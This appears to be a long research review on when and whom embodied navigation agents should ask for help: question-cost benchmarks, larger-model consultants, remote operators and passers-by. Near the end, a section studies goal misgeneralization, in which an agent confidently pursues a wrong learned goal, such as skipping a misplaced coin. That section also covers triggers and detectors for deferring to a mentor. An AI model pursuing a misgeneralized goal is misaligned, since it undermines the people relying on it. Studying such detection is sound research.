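*Ask When It Pays* introduces a benchmark that penalizes each question, and a navigator called TANDEM. The navigator receives a request such as "Find a laptop" in a simulated house that contains, on average across all episodes, ten other objects of the same kind. It can make 20 decisions, and up to ten of them can be questions. To succeed, it must stop within 1.5 metres of the right object, because the usual limit of three metres would often include another object of the same kind.

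Each question belongs to one of four types, and a successful episode loses some of its credit for every question asked:

| Type | What the answer covers | Penalty | Credit left after one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | What the target looks like | 0.182 | 83% |
| Region | Which room or area it is in | 0.162 | 85% |
| Route | Which way to go from here | 0.240 | 79% |
| Confirmation | Whether the object in view is the target | 0.103 | 90% |

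The *weighted success* of an episode is

weighted success = S · exp(−sum of the penalties)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Averaging over all episodes gives the weighted success rate. Suppose the navigator asks which room the laptop is in, asks the way at a junction, checks that it has found the right laptop, and stops beside it. The penalties add up to 0.162 + 0.240 + 0.103 = 0.505, and exp(−0.505) is about 0.60, so the episode earns 60% of a full success.

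Under weighted success, a navigator should ask only if the answer would multiply its chance of success by a large enough factor, whereas a fixed penalty per question requires the answer to add a certain number of percentage points. For a route question, the factor is exp(0.240), or 1.27. A navigator with a 20% chance of success should ask if the answer would raise it to just over 25%. One with a 70% chance needs the answer to raise it to 89%, and one that already succeeds more than 79% of the time should never ask for the route.

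The measure is lenient to weak navigators, and it doesn't penalize questions asked in a failed episode. On roughly the hardest third of episodes, TANDEM asked 5.3 questions on average and succeeded 31% of the time. In the other 69%, somebody answered the questions and still didn't get the laptop. That is surely worse for the user than a failure without any questions, but both score zero.

### Where the prices come from

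A question's true information gain can't be computed in a real house because nobody knows the right probabilities for where things are. The benchmark instead estimates it from existing navigation texts. These total 18,385 items, 3,677 from each of five datasets, and include route instructions, dialogues and object descriptions.

A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, read each text and marked every cue it contained from a list of 17, such as a colour, a room name, a landmark or a direction. It rated each cue's importance from 0 to 1, labelled how much it would reduce uncertainty (low, medium or high), and ranked the cues in order. Each kind of cue then received a score:

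U = λ₁ · average importance + λ₂ · share labelled "high" + λ₃ · share of texts that rank it first

Among the 17 cues, directions had an average importance of 0.80, with 60% of mentions labelled "high". Landmarks averaged 0.64, with only 5.5% of mentions labelled "high". The team sorted the cues into the four question types, averaged the scores within each type, and rescaled the results to get the penalties. They fixed the penalties before testing any navigator, so they couldn't adjust them to favour their own navigator.

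These penalties reflect a language model's estimate of how much people rely on each cue when they describe a route or an object, not how much effort it takes to answer. In Kwon and colleagues' study, people took more than three times as long to answer an open question as a yes-or-no question, but the penalty for asking about appearance is less than twice the penalty for a confirmation. The team penalizes informative answers more heavily because it wants to measure how much the navigator can do by itself, which is reasonable but different from measuring the user's effort.

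It also fits poorly with the paper's principle of asking the question that reduces uncertainty most relative to its penalty. If penalties were exactly proportional to information, every question would offer the same amount of information per unit of penalty, and the agent couldn't use the principle to choose between them.

The ranking of the costs is better supported than their overall size. The paper doesn't give the λ weights or explain the range used in the final rescaling, and that range determines whether asking looks worthwhile at all.

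### Fewer questions, similar success

The benchmark's most useful result comes from tests of four navigators built by other people. The team gave them the same question types and ran each one twice, first free to ask up to ten questions and then under TANDEM's cost-aware rules.

The best of the four was GTA ("Guide Them All"), which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed to follow route descriptions in *One Agent to Guide Them All*. It builds a three-dimensional map as it moves, writes down at each fork what it expects to find along each branch, and returns to the fork if it finds something else. It is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' *Good Time to Ask*, which has the same initials. The other three were AIUTA and two older language-model navigators, MapGPT and NavGPT.

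| Navigator | Free asking: success | Free asking: questions | Priced asking: success | Priced asking: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA (Guide Them All) | 26.7% | 8.25 | 26.0% | 3.44 |
| MapGPT | 15.9% | 8.87 | 16.5% | 3.28 |
| NavGPT | 14.8% | 9.02 | 14.3% | 3.21 |
| AIUTA | 18.6% | 9.06 | 13.0% | 2.61 |

GTA asked less than half as many questions, and its success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is three or four episodes out of 500. Its weighted success rate rose from 6.4% to 15.9%. If the 0.7-point drop is accurate, the extra questions would be worthwhile only for a user willing to answer almost 700 of them to prevent one failed search.

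AIUTA is the exception, with a drop of 5.6 points. It asked 3.6 route questions per episode in the free condition and none in the priced condition, so the drop probably came from losing directions rather than from asking less.

It is less clear that the penalties caused the agent's restraint in asking questions. According to the paper, the planning model is given the relative penalties at every decision, but the prompts in the appendix don't include them. The prompts do contain hand-written rules about when to ask and when to move, and an instruction to ask early about the target's appearance and location. The software also automatically asks for directions if the navigator has moved for several steps, is still far from the goal, and hasn't yet asked for them.

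Changing the model made little difference to the number of questions TANDEM asked. It asked 3.2 per episode with the weakest model tested and 3.7 with GPT-5.4, while its success rate rose from 17.8% to 41.6%. If the navigator were weighing each question against its own chance of success, the number of questions would probably have changed more. That number seems to depend mostly on the rules, and running them without any prices would show whether the prices help.

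### The navigator that asked nothing

TANDEM succeeded in 35.3% of episodes, asking 3.6 questions on average, and its weighted success rate was 21.4%. With questions switched off, it succeeded in 20.0% of episodes, and the paper reports a weighted success rate of 14.2%.

The second figure is odd. A navigator that asks nothing has no penalties, so its weighted success rate should equal its success rate, as the paper states both where it defines the measure and in the appendix. By that definition, the figure should be 20.0%.

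The likely explanation is that the silent navigator received a full description of the target at the start, while the one that asks questions received only "Find a laptop". If the team penalised that description as if it were one appearance answer and one region answer, the silent navigator would keep exp(−0.344), or 71%, of its score, which would reduce 20.0 to 14.2. The same penalty only roughly fits the results at a three-metre threshold, where it predicts 34.9% and the paper reports 34.2%. The appendix doesn't mention any penalty for descriptions.

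Charging for the description is defensible, because someone had to provide it. But it makes a large difference to the conclusion:

| | Silent, charged for its description | Silent, not charged | TANDEM with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted success within 1.5 m | 14.2% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Weighted success within 3 m | 34.2% | 49.2% | 40.8% |

Without the charge, the advantage of asking shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 500 episodes. At three metres, the silent navigator leads by more than eight points. Even at 1.5 metres, raising all four penalties by roughly 15% would eliminate the advantage of asking, and a different range in the rescaling could easily have changed the penalties by that much.

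The questions still raised plain success by 15.3 points over a navigator that started with more information. That is 4.3 points per question, so asking is worthwhile for anyone who would rather answer 23 questions than have one more search fail. Many people would probably answer that many to find a lost passport, but not to find a cup.

Part of the gain may come from progress reports rather than the answers. After a route question, the software reports at each step whether the navigator is making progress towards the place in the hint, and it can signal when the navigator is close enough to stop. A navigator that asks nothing gets no such reports. The silent version came within 1.5 metres of the target in 34.0% of episodes but stopped there in only 20.0%. The asking version came that close in 50.0% and stopped there in 35.3%. Once close, the asking version was therefore more likely to stop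 at the target, and both the confirmation answers and the progress reports could have helped. The penalty of 0.240 covers the answers and reports together, so the benchmark can't show how much the sentence of directions contributed.

### Limiting the number of questions

Huang and colleagues avoid prices altogether. For VL-LN, they ran the same navigator with different limits on the number of questions per episode and averaged the improvement. They call the result *Mean Success Progress*:

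MSP = (1/n) · Σ (Sᵢ − S₀)

Sᵢ is the success rate when the navigator can ask up to i questions, S₀ is its success rate with no questions, and n is the highest question limit, here five.

| Question limit | Questions asked per episode | Success rate | Gain over no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4% | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 18.0% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 18.2% | 2.8 |
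| 5 | 1.76 | 20.2% | 4.8 |

The gains add up to 13.8, and dividing by five gives an average of 2.76 points. The average is higher when a navigator benefits from its first questions. A navigator that gained all 4.8 points from its first question would score 4.8, while one that gained nothing until the fifth would score 0.96.

The table, which is more informative than the average, shows that a single question added almost nothing. The navigator usually asked about the target's appearance, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this left it no chance to ask anything more useful. But on the same benchmark, one appearance question raised SAIN's success by nine points. SAIN stores the answer and compares every candidate with it. The question was therefore a good one, and the first navigator apparently made poor use of the answer.

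The last row is hard to believe. Raising the limit from four to five led to about ten more questions over the 500 test episodes and ten more successes, so nearly every extra question would have had to turn a failure into a success. Most of that jump is probably chance, and if the success rate had stayed at 18.2%, the score would have been 2.36 instead of 2.76. The measure also averages five differences from the same baseline, so chance variation in the baseline affects all of them, and the score should be reported with an error margin.

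When the navigator started with a full description of the target, the score fell to 2.16, as one would hope, since a navigator that already knows what the object looks like has less to learn.

### What to check in a study

A result showing that questions help is much more convincing if the study includes these five things.

1. **Random asking at the same rate.** Any help from someone who knows the way tends to raise success, so the study has to show that the timing mattered. In Nguyen and colleagues' VNLA experiment, requests at random moments produced 19 of the 28 points gained in new houses. Neither TANDEM nor VL-LN has this control. TANDEM's route questions do come at plausible moments, mostly in long corridors, at junctions and at dead ends, with only 7% inside closed rooms. To show that they helped, the team compared the area explored before each question with the area explored over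 a similar stretch afterwards, which was 22% smaller on easy episodes and 47% smaller on hard ones. But a navigator that asks when it has been wandering will often wander less afterwards anyway. Random questions of the same types would help separate the two effects.

2. **The same information at the start.** Sometimes a conversation achieves no more than a better first sentence would have. Huang and colleagues gave their dialogue-trained navigator a full description and left its questions unanswered, and it succeeded in 21.8% of episodes. With only a category but with answers, it succeeded in 20.2%. TANDEM did much better with questions than with a description, probably because directions depend on where the robot is standing and nobody can give them all in advance.

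3. **A helper that makes mistakes.** Distorted marks cost Zhang and colleagues' agent an average of 12.4 points of success across familiar and new kitchens and objects. Weighted success has no term for wrong answers, so a study that uses it should report the score at several error rates and say at what point the navigator would do better not to ask.

4. **Buildings and objects the navigator hasn't seen.** The value of asking can disappear outside the training set. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with a helper in a quarter of its episodes gained 11 points from having one in familiar kitchens. With new objects in new kitchens, its success was 7.9% without a helper and 6.6% with one.

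5. **The full curve of success against ask rate.** A single score depends on the price that the researchers chose, and users differ in how much they mind being asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtract a charge for each question or correction from the accuracy of the final answer, then plot the best result for each method over a range of charges. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, their program led as soon as a question cost more than 0.8 points of accuracy, and it came second when questions were free. A navigation study could do the same with the success and question counts it already records. On ENCP's curve, for instance, a user who thinks a question costs five points of success should choose the setting that asks about twice per route, because the questions beyond that add only three or four points each.

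## Whom to ask: a stronger model, a remote operator or a passer-by

Benchmarks can penalize each question, but they provide the helper. Outside a simulator, the navigator has to find one, and possible helpers differ in what they know. A larger model may be better at telling a study from a bedroom, but it lacks information about which mug the user wants. A passer-by may know the way to the station but not the layout of the user's flat. The navigator should therefore try the least burdensome source that could provide the answer, which is often its own camera.

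### Looking again

*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) presents CLUE, a system that handles vague requests without asking anyone. It runs on Spot, a four-legged robot with a gripper. One request was to find the barrel with the hazardous content, in a place the robot had never seen.

As Spot walks, the software builds a map of what the camera recorded at each point, searchable with words. A language model predicts what kind of object would satisfy the request. The software finds matching spots on the map, groups them into candidates, and works out where Spot should stand to inspect each one. If "red backpack" finds nothing, the language model can try "backpack" and then "bag". At each candidate, a vision model answers a specific question about the image. The language model keeps a list of what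 it has confirmed, what it has ruled out and what is still unknown, and makes a new plan after each result.

In the barrel task, the map showed three possible barrels. One turned out not to be a barrel, and tarps covered the other two. Spot pulled off the tarps, read the signs underneath, and found the dangerous chemicals.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 15 tasks, once each, in two indoor areas and outside an office park. They compared CLUE with a version that received step-by-step instructions and with one that trusted its first map search.

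| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Receives step-by-step instructions | 14 of 15 | 175 s |
| CLUE | 13 of 15 | 223 s |
| Trusts its first map search | 3 of 15 | 115 s |

Step-by-step instructions are about the best answer any helper could give. Here they led to one more success in 15 tasks and saved 48 seconds, though a person might need longer than that to type them. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the gap between 13 and three successes is too large to be. Looking took nearly twice as many actions and 2.6 times as many calls to the vision model.

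Looking for details relevant to the task also helped. Ravichandran and colleagues tested a system that describes everything it sees before it knows the task. It completed two of the nine laboratory tasks, while CLUE completed seven. The general descriptions often left out the detail that the task depended on, and they couldn't include what was hidden under a tarp.

When a user told CLUE, "I need something to carry my robot outside", it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. Because CLUE had misinterpreted the request, more photographs of the room would not have helped much, but a short question to the user probably would have.

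### Consulting a larger model

The navigator can also send what it sees to a larger model. This takes computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. *CLASH* combines a small navigator of about one billion parameters with a general-purpose model of 72 billion. When the small navigator's prediction set contains several moves, the large model receives the instruction, the route so far, the small navigator's suggestion and a panorama marked with the candidate moves. It then outputs its written reasoning, a move and a confidence level.

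If the two models disagree, the software blends their choices:

p(final) = (1 − w) · p(small) + w · p(large)

The weight w is the number of moves in the set divided by ten, capped at 0.9. The large model's stated confidence goes to the move it picked, and every other move gets zero.

In one episode, the small navigator gave its first choice 0.56 and its second 0.43, and the large model preferred the second. With two moves in the set, the large model's weight w is 0.2. The first choice then scores 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45. The second scores 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.34 plus a fifth of the large model's confidence, so it wins if that confidence is above about 0.52. The second move won, and it was the right one. If the small navigator had given the moves 0.7 and 0.3, the second could have reached only 0.44 against 0.56. With two moves in the set, the large model can therefore overturn only a near tie, even at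 full confidence.

That may be one reason why the gain was so small. In new houses, the small navigator alone succeeded in 64.5% of episodes and the combination in 64.6%, while SPL fell from 57.9% to 55.2%. When success required stopping within one metre instead of three, the combination's success rate was about 9% higher in relative terms than the small navigator's. Using entropy instead of conformal prediction to decide when to consult the large model gave 64.0%, but 1,839 episodes are too few to tell which method is better.

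An average step took 3.6 seconds and an average episode 32 seconds, with the large model running on four data-centre processors. ETPNav, an older, small navigator, took less than a second for a whole episode.

The case for the large model is stronger on a physical robot. The team ran 40 episodes in university buildings, which look quite different from the homes in the training data. Success averaged 55% with the 72-billion-parameter model and 35% with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to replace it, although the two had scored almost the same in simulation. Broad knowledge seems to matter more in unfamiliar kinds of buildings. Both models were consultants, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much the small navigator gained from consulting either one.

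In *LLM as Copilot for Coarse-grained Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), Qiao, Liu and colleagues had a navigator get help from a language model that can't process images. The navigator gets short requests such as "Go clean the mirror in the bathroom". It asks for help when the entropy of its next move reaches 1 bit, the level of an even choice between two doors. Another program describes each view in words for the language model, which has seven billion parameters. The language model then chooses one of four kinds of guidance and writes it, and the navigator adds the text to its instruction.

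| Guidance when the navigator is unsure | Success in new houses |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| One kind, chosen at random | 53.8% |
| All four kinds together | 55.5% |
| Always the location | 56.8% |
| The kind the language model chooses | 57.4% |

Location guidance describes where the navigator is and where it is meant to go. By itself, it produced four of the 4.6 points gained. In one example, the request was to go to the kitchen and wipe the counter. The navigator stopped because the guidance included the fact that it was already in a kitchen. The language model only combined facts that the navigator already had but wasn't using.

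Guidance about the destination is less reliable, because the language model has to invent it. For a request about a lamp in a bedroom, it described a queen-sized bed with white linens. If the bedroom actually has a bunk bed, this could send the navigator past the right door. Qiao and colleagues also trained the navigator with the guidance, so some of the improvement may come from better training. The evidence for the timing of the advice is weaker than the evidence for its content, because they didn't test asking at random moments, and varying the threshold from 0.8 to 1.4 bits changed SPL by only about one point.

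If the request is ambiguous, either consultant can only make an educated guess at what the user meant, and a confident guess may be worse than no answer if it stops the navigator from asking the user.

### A remote operator

A trained operator who watches the camera feed can take over when the navigator is stuck. Igbinedion and Karaman's trial with a person at a joystick suggests this can work well, at least when the operator knows the building and can see the goal's coordinates. An operator who has only a written message may not even know which floor the robot is on, as DialNav's human helpers found.

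A supervisor has to be available when the robot needs help. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* lists several problems with relying on supervisors: their monitoring time is expensive, the robot's performance depends on their skill, and they may not be nearby to move an obstacle that a passer-by could push aside.

Sharing one operator among many robots cuts the cost but makes answers late. Suppose a call takes one minute on average, and both the timing and the length of calls vary at random. By a standard queueing formula, the average wait before the operator answers is

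wait = call length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the operator's time spent on calls. At 30 calls an hour, u is 0.5 and a robot waits one minute. At 48 calls an hour, u is 0.8 and it waits four. A fleet that asks 60% more often therefore waits four times as long, and each robot's extra questions delay all the others. Simulated helpers answer at once, so a trigger tuned with one of them will ask too often for a shared operator.

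### Asking the way across Munich

A robot can avoid paying an operator by asking passers-by for help. In the best-known trial, Martin Buss's team at the Technical University of Munich sent the Autonomous City Explorer (ACE) from the university to Marienplatz, the city's central square. ACE had no map or satellite positioning, and its route was about 1.5 kilometres long. *Navigation through urban environments by visual perception and interaction* (Mühlbauer, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2009) says the route included busy roads and crowded public places.

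The robot ACE recognised people by their movement and upright posture, rolled towards one, and turned its head, a touchscreen with an animated mouth, to face them. According to Popular Science's *Robot of the Week* (2009), it asked the person to touch the screen if they were willing to help, then to point in the right direction. Software worked out the direction from the person's posture, and ACE thanked them and set off. People could also mark the goal on a still image on the screen (*Robots asking for directions*, 2010).

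*Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (2009) reports that ACE's trip took about five hours and involved 38 people. That is about one person every 40 metres, and nearly eight minutes per person. A pedestrian would cover the distance in about 20 minutes. ACE made good progress until it reached a busy pedestrian area, where 21 onlookers stopped to look at it and talk to it. Their attention seems to have slowed the robot down, although a crowd is usually a good place to find someone who knows the way.

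ACE got wrong directions once. It followed them until it met an obstacle, then asked someone else, who put it back on the right route. One known error among 38 people is encouraging, but there could have been more, since a slightly wrong direction might have gone unnoticed if the next person corrected it. The error also affected ACE more than it would have affected a pedestrian, who might notice that the street was leading away from the centre. The team was working on a check for implausible directions.

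Repeating the answer back is another safeguard. The robot ACE (Bauer, Wollherr and Buss, 2009) stores the directions as a graph of places and the connections between them, and uses the graph to give the person feedback, so the person can correct the robot before it leaves. This can catch misunderstandings, but not mistakes by a person who is confident in the wrong directions.

### When nobody answers

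ACE's successor, IURO, also asked pedestrians for directions in Munich. Reuters' *GERMANY: Robot gets from A to B by asking the way* describes a more human-looking machine than ACE, with 21 small motors to move its eyes, eyebrows, lips and ears so that people would find it approachable. *The interactive urban robot* reports six runs through the city centre, totalling over 24 hours of running time. IURO interacted with about 100 pedestrians, and 36 of those interactions included a full conversation about the route.

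Only about 36% of the encounters produced a full set of directions. Some of the other people may have only wanted to look at the robot, and some may have given partial directions. At that rate, a robot that needs full directions would have to approach nearly three people on average.

Missing and wrong answers reduce the value of asking more than one might expect. Take a fork with two equally likely streets and the same numbers as in the example of the two mugs, where a correct answer raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Now suppose that 36% of people answer and 90% of those are right. An answer then gives a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and without one the robot is back to 0.4. The average gain is

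0.36 × (0.72 − 0.4) = 0.115

With a penalty of 0.1 for approaching someone, asking is barely worthwhile. A navigator trained with a perfect simulated helper would expect more than three times the actual gain from asking, and would keep stopping people well past the point where asking is worthwhile.

Real answers also come in many forms. Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *I Can't Help Myself!*, had a robot ask strangers for directions and studied their replies. The replies included both geometry, such as which way to turn, and how places connect. A robot that understands only one kind of information will miss part of a good answer. ACE's designers dealt with this by having people point, which gives less detail but is something the robot can use. Today's language models can probably handle the spoken replies, but the robot still has to match "past the stairs" to the right stairs.

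The way a robot asks for help affects whether people stop. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared playful requests with plain speech and with displays of emotion, in a virtual-reality study with 24 participants. The playful requests made people more willing to help. But stopping to help in virtual reality doesn't make anyone late, and people who enjoy a playful request at first could find it irritating after many encounters.

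### Neighbours who see the robot every day

A robot that works in one building keeps meeting the same people, so it can learn who helps. Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots are the main example. These wheeled robots carry things and guide visitors around office buildings, but they have no arms, so to take a lift they have to find someone to press the button. Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso used the term *symbiotic autonomy* for this arrangement, in which the robot does jobs for people and they help it with what it can't do or isn't sure of.

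Rosenthal and colleagues measured how available the occupants of one floor were and how willing they were to help a robot. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* reports that the occupants were willing to help with all three tasks the robot needed help with, whether the request was large or small. The robot went to available, willing people instead of waiting for someone to come by. So in offices, the main difficulty may be finding someone who is free rather than keeping the request short.

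A person who is available to help may still give a wrong answer, so CoBot's model assigns each location two probabilities, one that somebody there will answer and one that the answer will be correct. The robot estimates both while it works, and its planner can then choose a route partly based on how likely people along it are to give correct help.

A made-up example shows how this can change the route. A robot can reach a meeting room in three minutes along an empty corridor or in five minutes past some offices. On either route, there is a 40% chance that it loses track of its position. Recovering alone takes ten minutes, while a correct answer from a person cuts that to one. Near the offices, someone is available 70% of the time and right 90% of the time, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.63. The expected times are:

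- empty corridor: 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.0 minutes
- past the offices: 5 + 0.4 × (0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 10) = 6.7 minutes

The longer route is slightly faster. If people are available only half the time, for example at lunch, the chance of a correct answer falls to 0.45 and the office route takes 7.4 minutes on average, so the robot should take the corridor. A navigator that waits until it is lost to decide whether to ask can't make this choice, because it has already picked its route.

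A planner like this one will keep sending the robot to the most helpful person, because that person has the highest probabilities. If a robot needs help 12 times a day on a floor with ten willing people, the one nearest the lift could get all 12 requests. Raising the penalty each time someone helps, then lowering it over the following days, would spread the work. The Munich trials provide little evidence about how much repeated requests annoy people, since most pedestrians met the robot only once. Measuring this would require studying the same people over weeks, and the willingness they express at the start may not last.

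### Asking less on the second visit

A navigator that remembers the answers also places less burden on helpers. Sheng and colleagues give their navigator a memory of places, each stored with a position, a description, photographs and any conversation that took place there. The navigator can search these records, look at old photographs and correct wrong entries.

The experiment covered 100 routes under three conditions with each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. On the repeat visits, the navigator had its records from the first visit but couldn't ask questions.

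| Model and condition | Success | SPL | Questions per episode | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no questions | 86% | 63.7% | 0 | 170 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, questions | 100% | 82.2% | 1.7 | 164 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeat visit | 100% | 93.3% | 0 | 107 s |
| DeepSeek, no questions | 55% | 39.5% | 0 | 361 s |
| DeepSeek, questions | 98% | 70.8% | 3.2 | 459 s |
| DeepSeek, repeat visit | 99% | 86.0% | 0 | 141 s |

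With memory, both models did at least as well without a helper as they had with one, and took shorter routes. But the repeat visits used the same 100 routes, which makes this a very easy test of memory. The navigator's photographs and record of the path might have been enough without the helper's answers. A harder test would send it to a new destination in the same house and count how many questions it still needed to ask.

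The table also gives a rough estimate of what human help is worth. DeepSeek with questions cost three cents per episode and succeeded more often than GPT-6 Astra without questions, which cost $1.22. Asking 3.2 questions saved $1.19, or about 37 cents per question. A company would save money only if it paid an operator less than that per answer, leaving aside the higher success rate and the nearly five extra minutes per trip. A user at home might well prefer to pay for the stronger model.

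Most of the improvement on these routes came from asking for confirmation of arrival. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra got answers to all its earlier questions, but Sheng and colleagues ended the episode as soon as it first asked for confirmation that it had arrived. Success was 90%, compared with 86% with no questions and 100% with all of them, so ten of the 14 percentage points gained depended on confirming arrival. Zhou and colleagues' audit had found a similar weakness in a model that doubted it had arrived but stopped anyway. Asking before the final stop looks like the best single use of a helper for a navigator this strong.

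It also relies on a helper who knows exactly where the goal is, as the simulated guide did. A passer-by who doesn't know the robot's errand can't confirm that the robot has finished it. Even someone who does know may apply a looser standard than the benchmark. In one episode that most people would call a success, the guide correctly confirmed the bookcase the navigator was looking for, but the episode counted as a failure because the navigator stopped 73 centimetres from the marked position and the limit was 25.

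On VL-LN and CoIN-Bench, where the request names only a category, the same system succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and all 100, respectively, asking about three questions per episode. GG-Nav had reached 42.0% and 19.6%. Two people working together reached 93% on VL-LN in Huang and colleagues' trial, so the navigator's skill no longer limits success much on these benchmarks. However, the guide could describe the whole route in its own words, which VL-LN's standard helper can't, and the system wasn't tested without questions, so it is unclear how much of the success came from asking.

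Sheng and colleagues also tested the system on a physical robot, with three errands over two days. On the first evening, the robot travelled about 87 metres from room 625 to a lift at the other end of the floor. It asked for directions once, near a glass office beside a table-tennis table, and stored that office as a landmark. When the user sent it back, the door of room 625, which had been open earlier, was closed. The robot asked someone nearby to open the door, checked with its camera that the way was clear, and went in. The next morning, it asked which place the user meant, then navigated about 60 metres to the glass office in different light.

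Three successful errands are too few to establish a success rate. In one of them, though, the robot needed someone to open a door, which neither a larger model nor a remote operator without an arm at the scene could have done. The robot's record of an open door was also out of date within one evening, so it had to check its memory against what it saw before deciding whether to ask for help.

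## Deferring when conditions differ from training

Sheng and colleagues' robot asked for help with the closed door because it detected that the door was closed. A change the agent doesn't detect is more dangerous. Conformal thresholds calibrated in familiar houses lose some of their coverage in new ones, and the navigator gets no warning when that happens.

The hardest case is an agent that learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent's goal matches the intended one during training and differs from it only later. Suppose every bedroom in a navigator's training houses is at the end of a corridor. The navigator may learn to walk to the ends of corridors, and in a house with a different layout it will still do so skilfully and with no sign of uncertainty.

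### The coin in the wrong place

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help protects such an agent. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent jumped over it and kept going right.

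The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. The team trained a second agent on the test levels to serve as the mentor. The mentor chose the first agent's next action whenever that agent asked for help.

Researchers compared five triggers for asking for help, all based on the agent's scores for its possible actions: the highest probability, the highest raw score, the probability and the raw score of the action it picked, and the entropy. They set each threshold using values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was in the lowest 20% of those recorded in training.

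With that threshold, the agent also asked for help at about 20% of steps in the test levels, and its rates of asking at the other thresholds matched those in training just as closely. The agent was therefore about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

All five triggers raised the agent's average reward, even at low ask rates, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues observed this by examining the runs but gave no percentage for how often the request came too late.

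The delay makes sense given that the agent had learned to go right. Its probabilities reflect how sure it is about the next move towards that goal. A coin on the floor doesn't make going right harder, so the agent's usual behaviour works until it reaches the wall. Under the value-of-asking rule, the agent overestimates its chance of success if it acts, because it is estimating success at the wrong task.

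The team then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which measures how far a new image lies from the training images. It did clearly better than the five action-based triggers when applied to the agent's internal summary of the image, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, worked much better than the action-based triggers and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

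To see how good a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two of them directly on the test levels, which a designer normally can't do. Both did far better than every other method. The trigger given the raw image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given only the agent's internal summary asked at 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

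They conclude that the agent's internal summary doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, a trigger that uses only this summary couldn't detect a misplaced coin, however it was tuned. The evidence is indirect, though, and training a small network to locate the coin from the summary would test this more directly.

A designer can also address the problem during training by including levels where going right doesn't get the agent the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does a version of this by favouring training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

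### Nineteen environments

CoinRun is only one game, so some of the same researchers built a larger benchmark. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains without the expert on one version of each task, then faces a harder or unfamiliar version where the expert can take over for any step. Its score is the reward it earns minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, combined over a range of penalty sizes.

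The designer has to set the trigger's threshold without access to the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues made a weaker version of the agent by cutting its training short. They had it attempt the training tasks with the fully trained agent acting as the expert, and kept the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Designers of navigation agents could do the same with little extra work, since they usually have half-trained versions saved already.

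The team compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. That count slightly overstates how much the best approach varies by environment, because many of the methods are close variants that split the wins. Still, asking for help at random, at a tuned rate, again beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments.

The comparison with the best achievable trigger is more informative. As in CoinRun, the researchers approximated it by training triggers on the test conditions with the expert present. These triggers did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments. On a box-packing task with a robot arm, the worst of these triggers scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73, a gap of about 14%. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the gap was between 21% and 40%.

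In most environments, choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions barely helped, so the weakness was in the triggers, which base each decision on one score and one cut-off. In 15 environments, the specially trained triggers also did better with the raw observation, alone or combined with the agent's internal state, than with the internal state alone, which fits the explanation for the missed coin.

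Ordinary triggers came close to the best in three environments. In one of these, a maze with a gap in a strip of lava, the agent became unsure on the same squares that were dangerous. Confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the earlier CoinRun result, so a designer can't assume that either signal will work in a new setting.

### When the object isn't there

Most navigators also train only on instructions whose target exists. VLN-NF, Su and colleagues' benchmark of missing objects, pairs each instruction altered to name an absent object with its original. In one pair, the original instruction is to turn off an exhaust fan in the laundry room, and the altered one is to sit on a stool in the same room, which has no stool. A manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those checked.

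Their own navigator, ROAM, has two stages. A trained navigator (DUET) finds the room, then a language model chooses where to look inside it, using captions of each view and an estimate of the open floor space in each direction. The table gives results for 718 pairs of instructions in new houses. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Navigator | Reached the room | Reached it and judged correctly | Correct once in the room |
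|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% |
| DUET with a "not found" option | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

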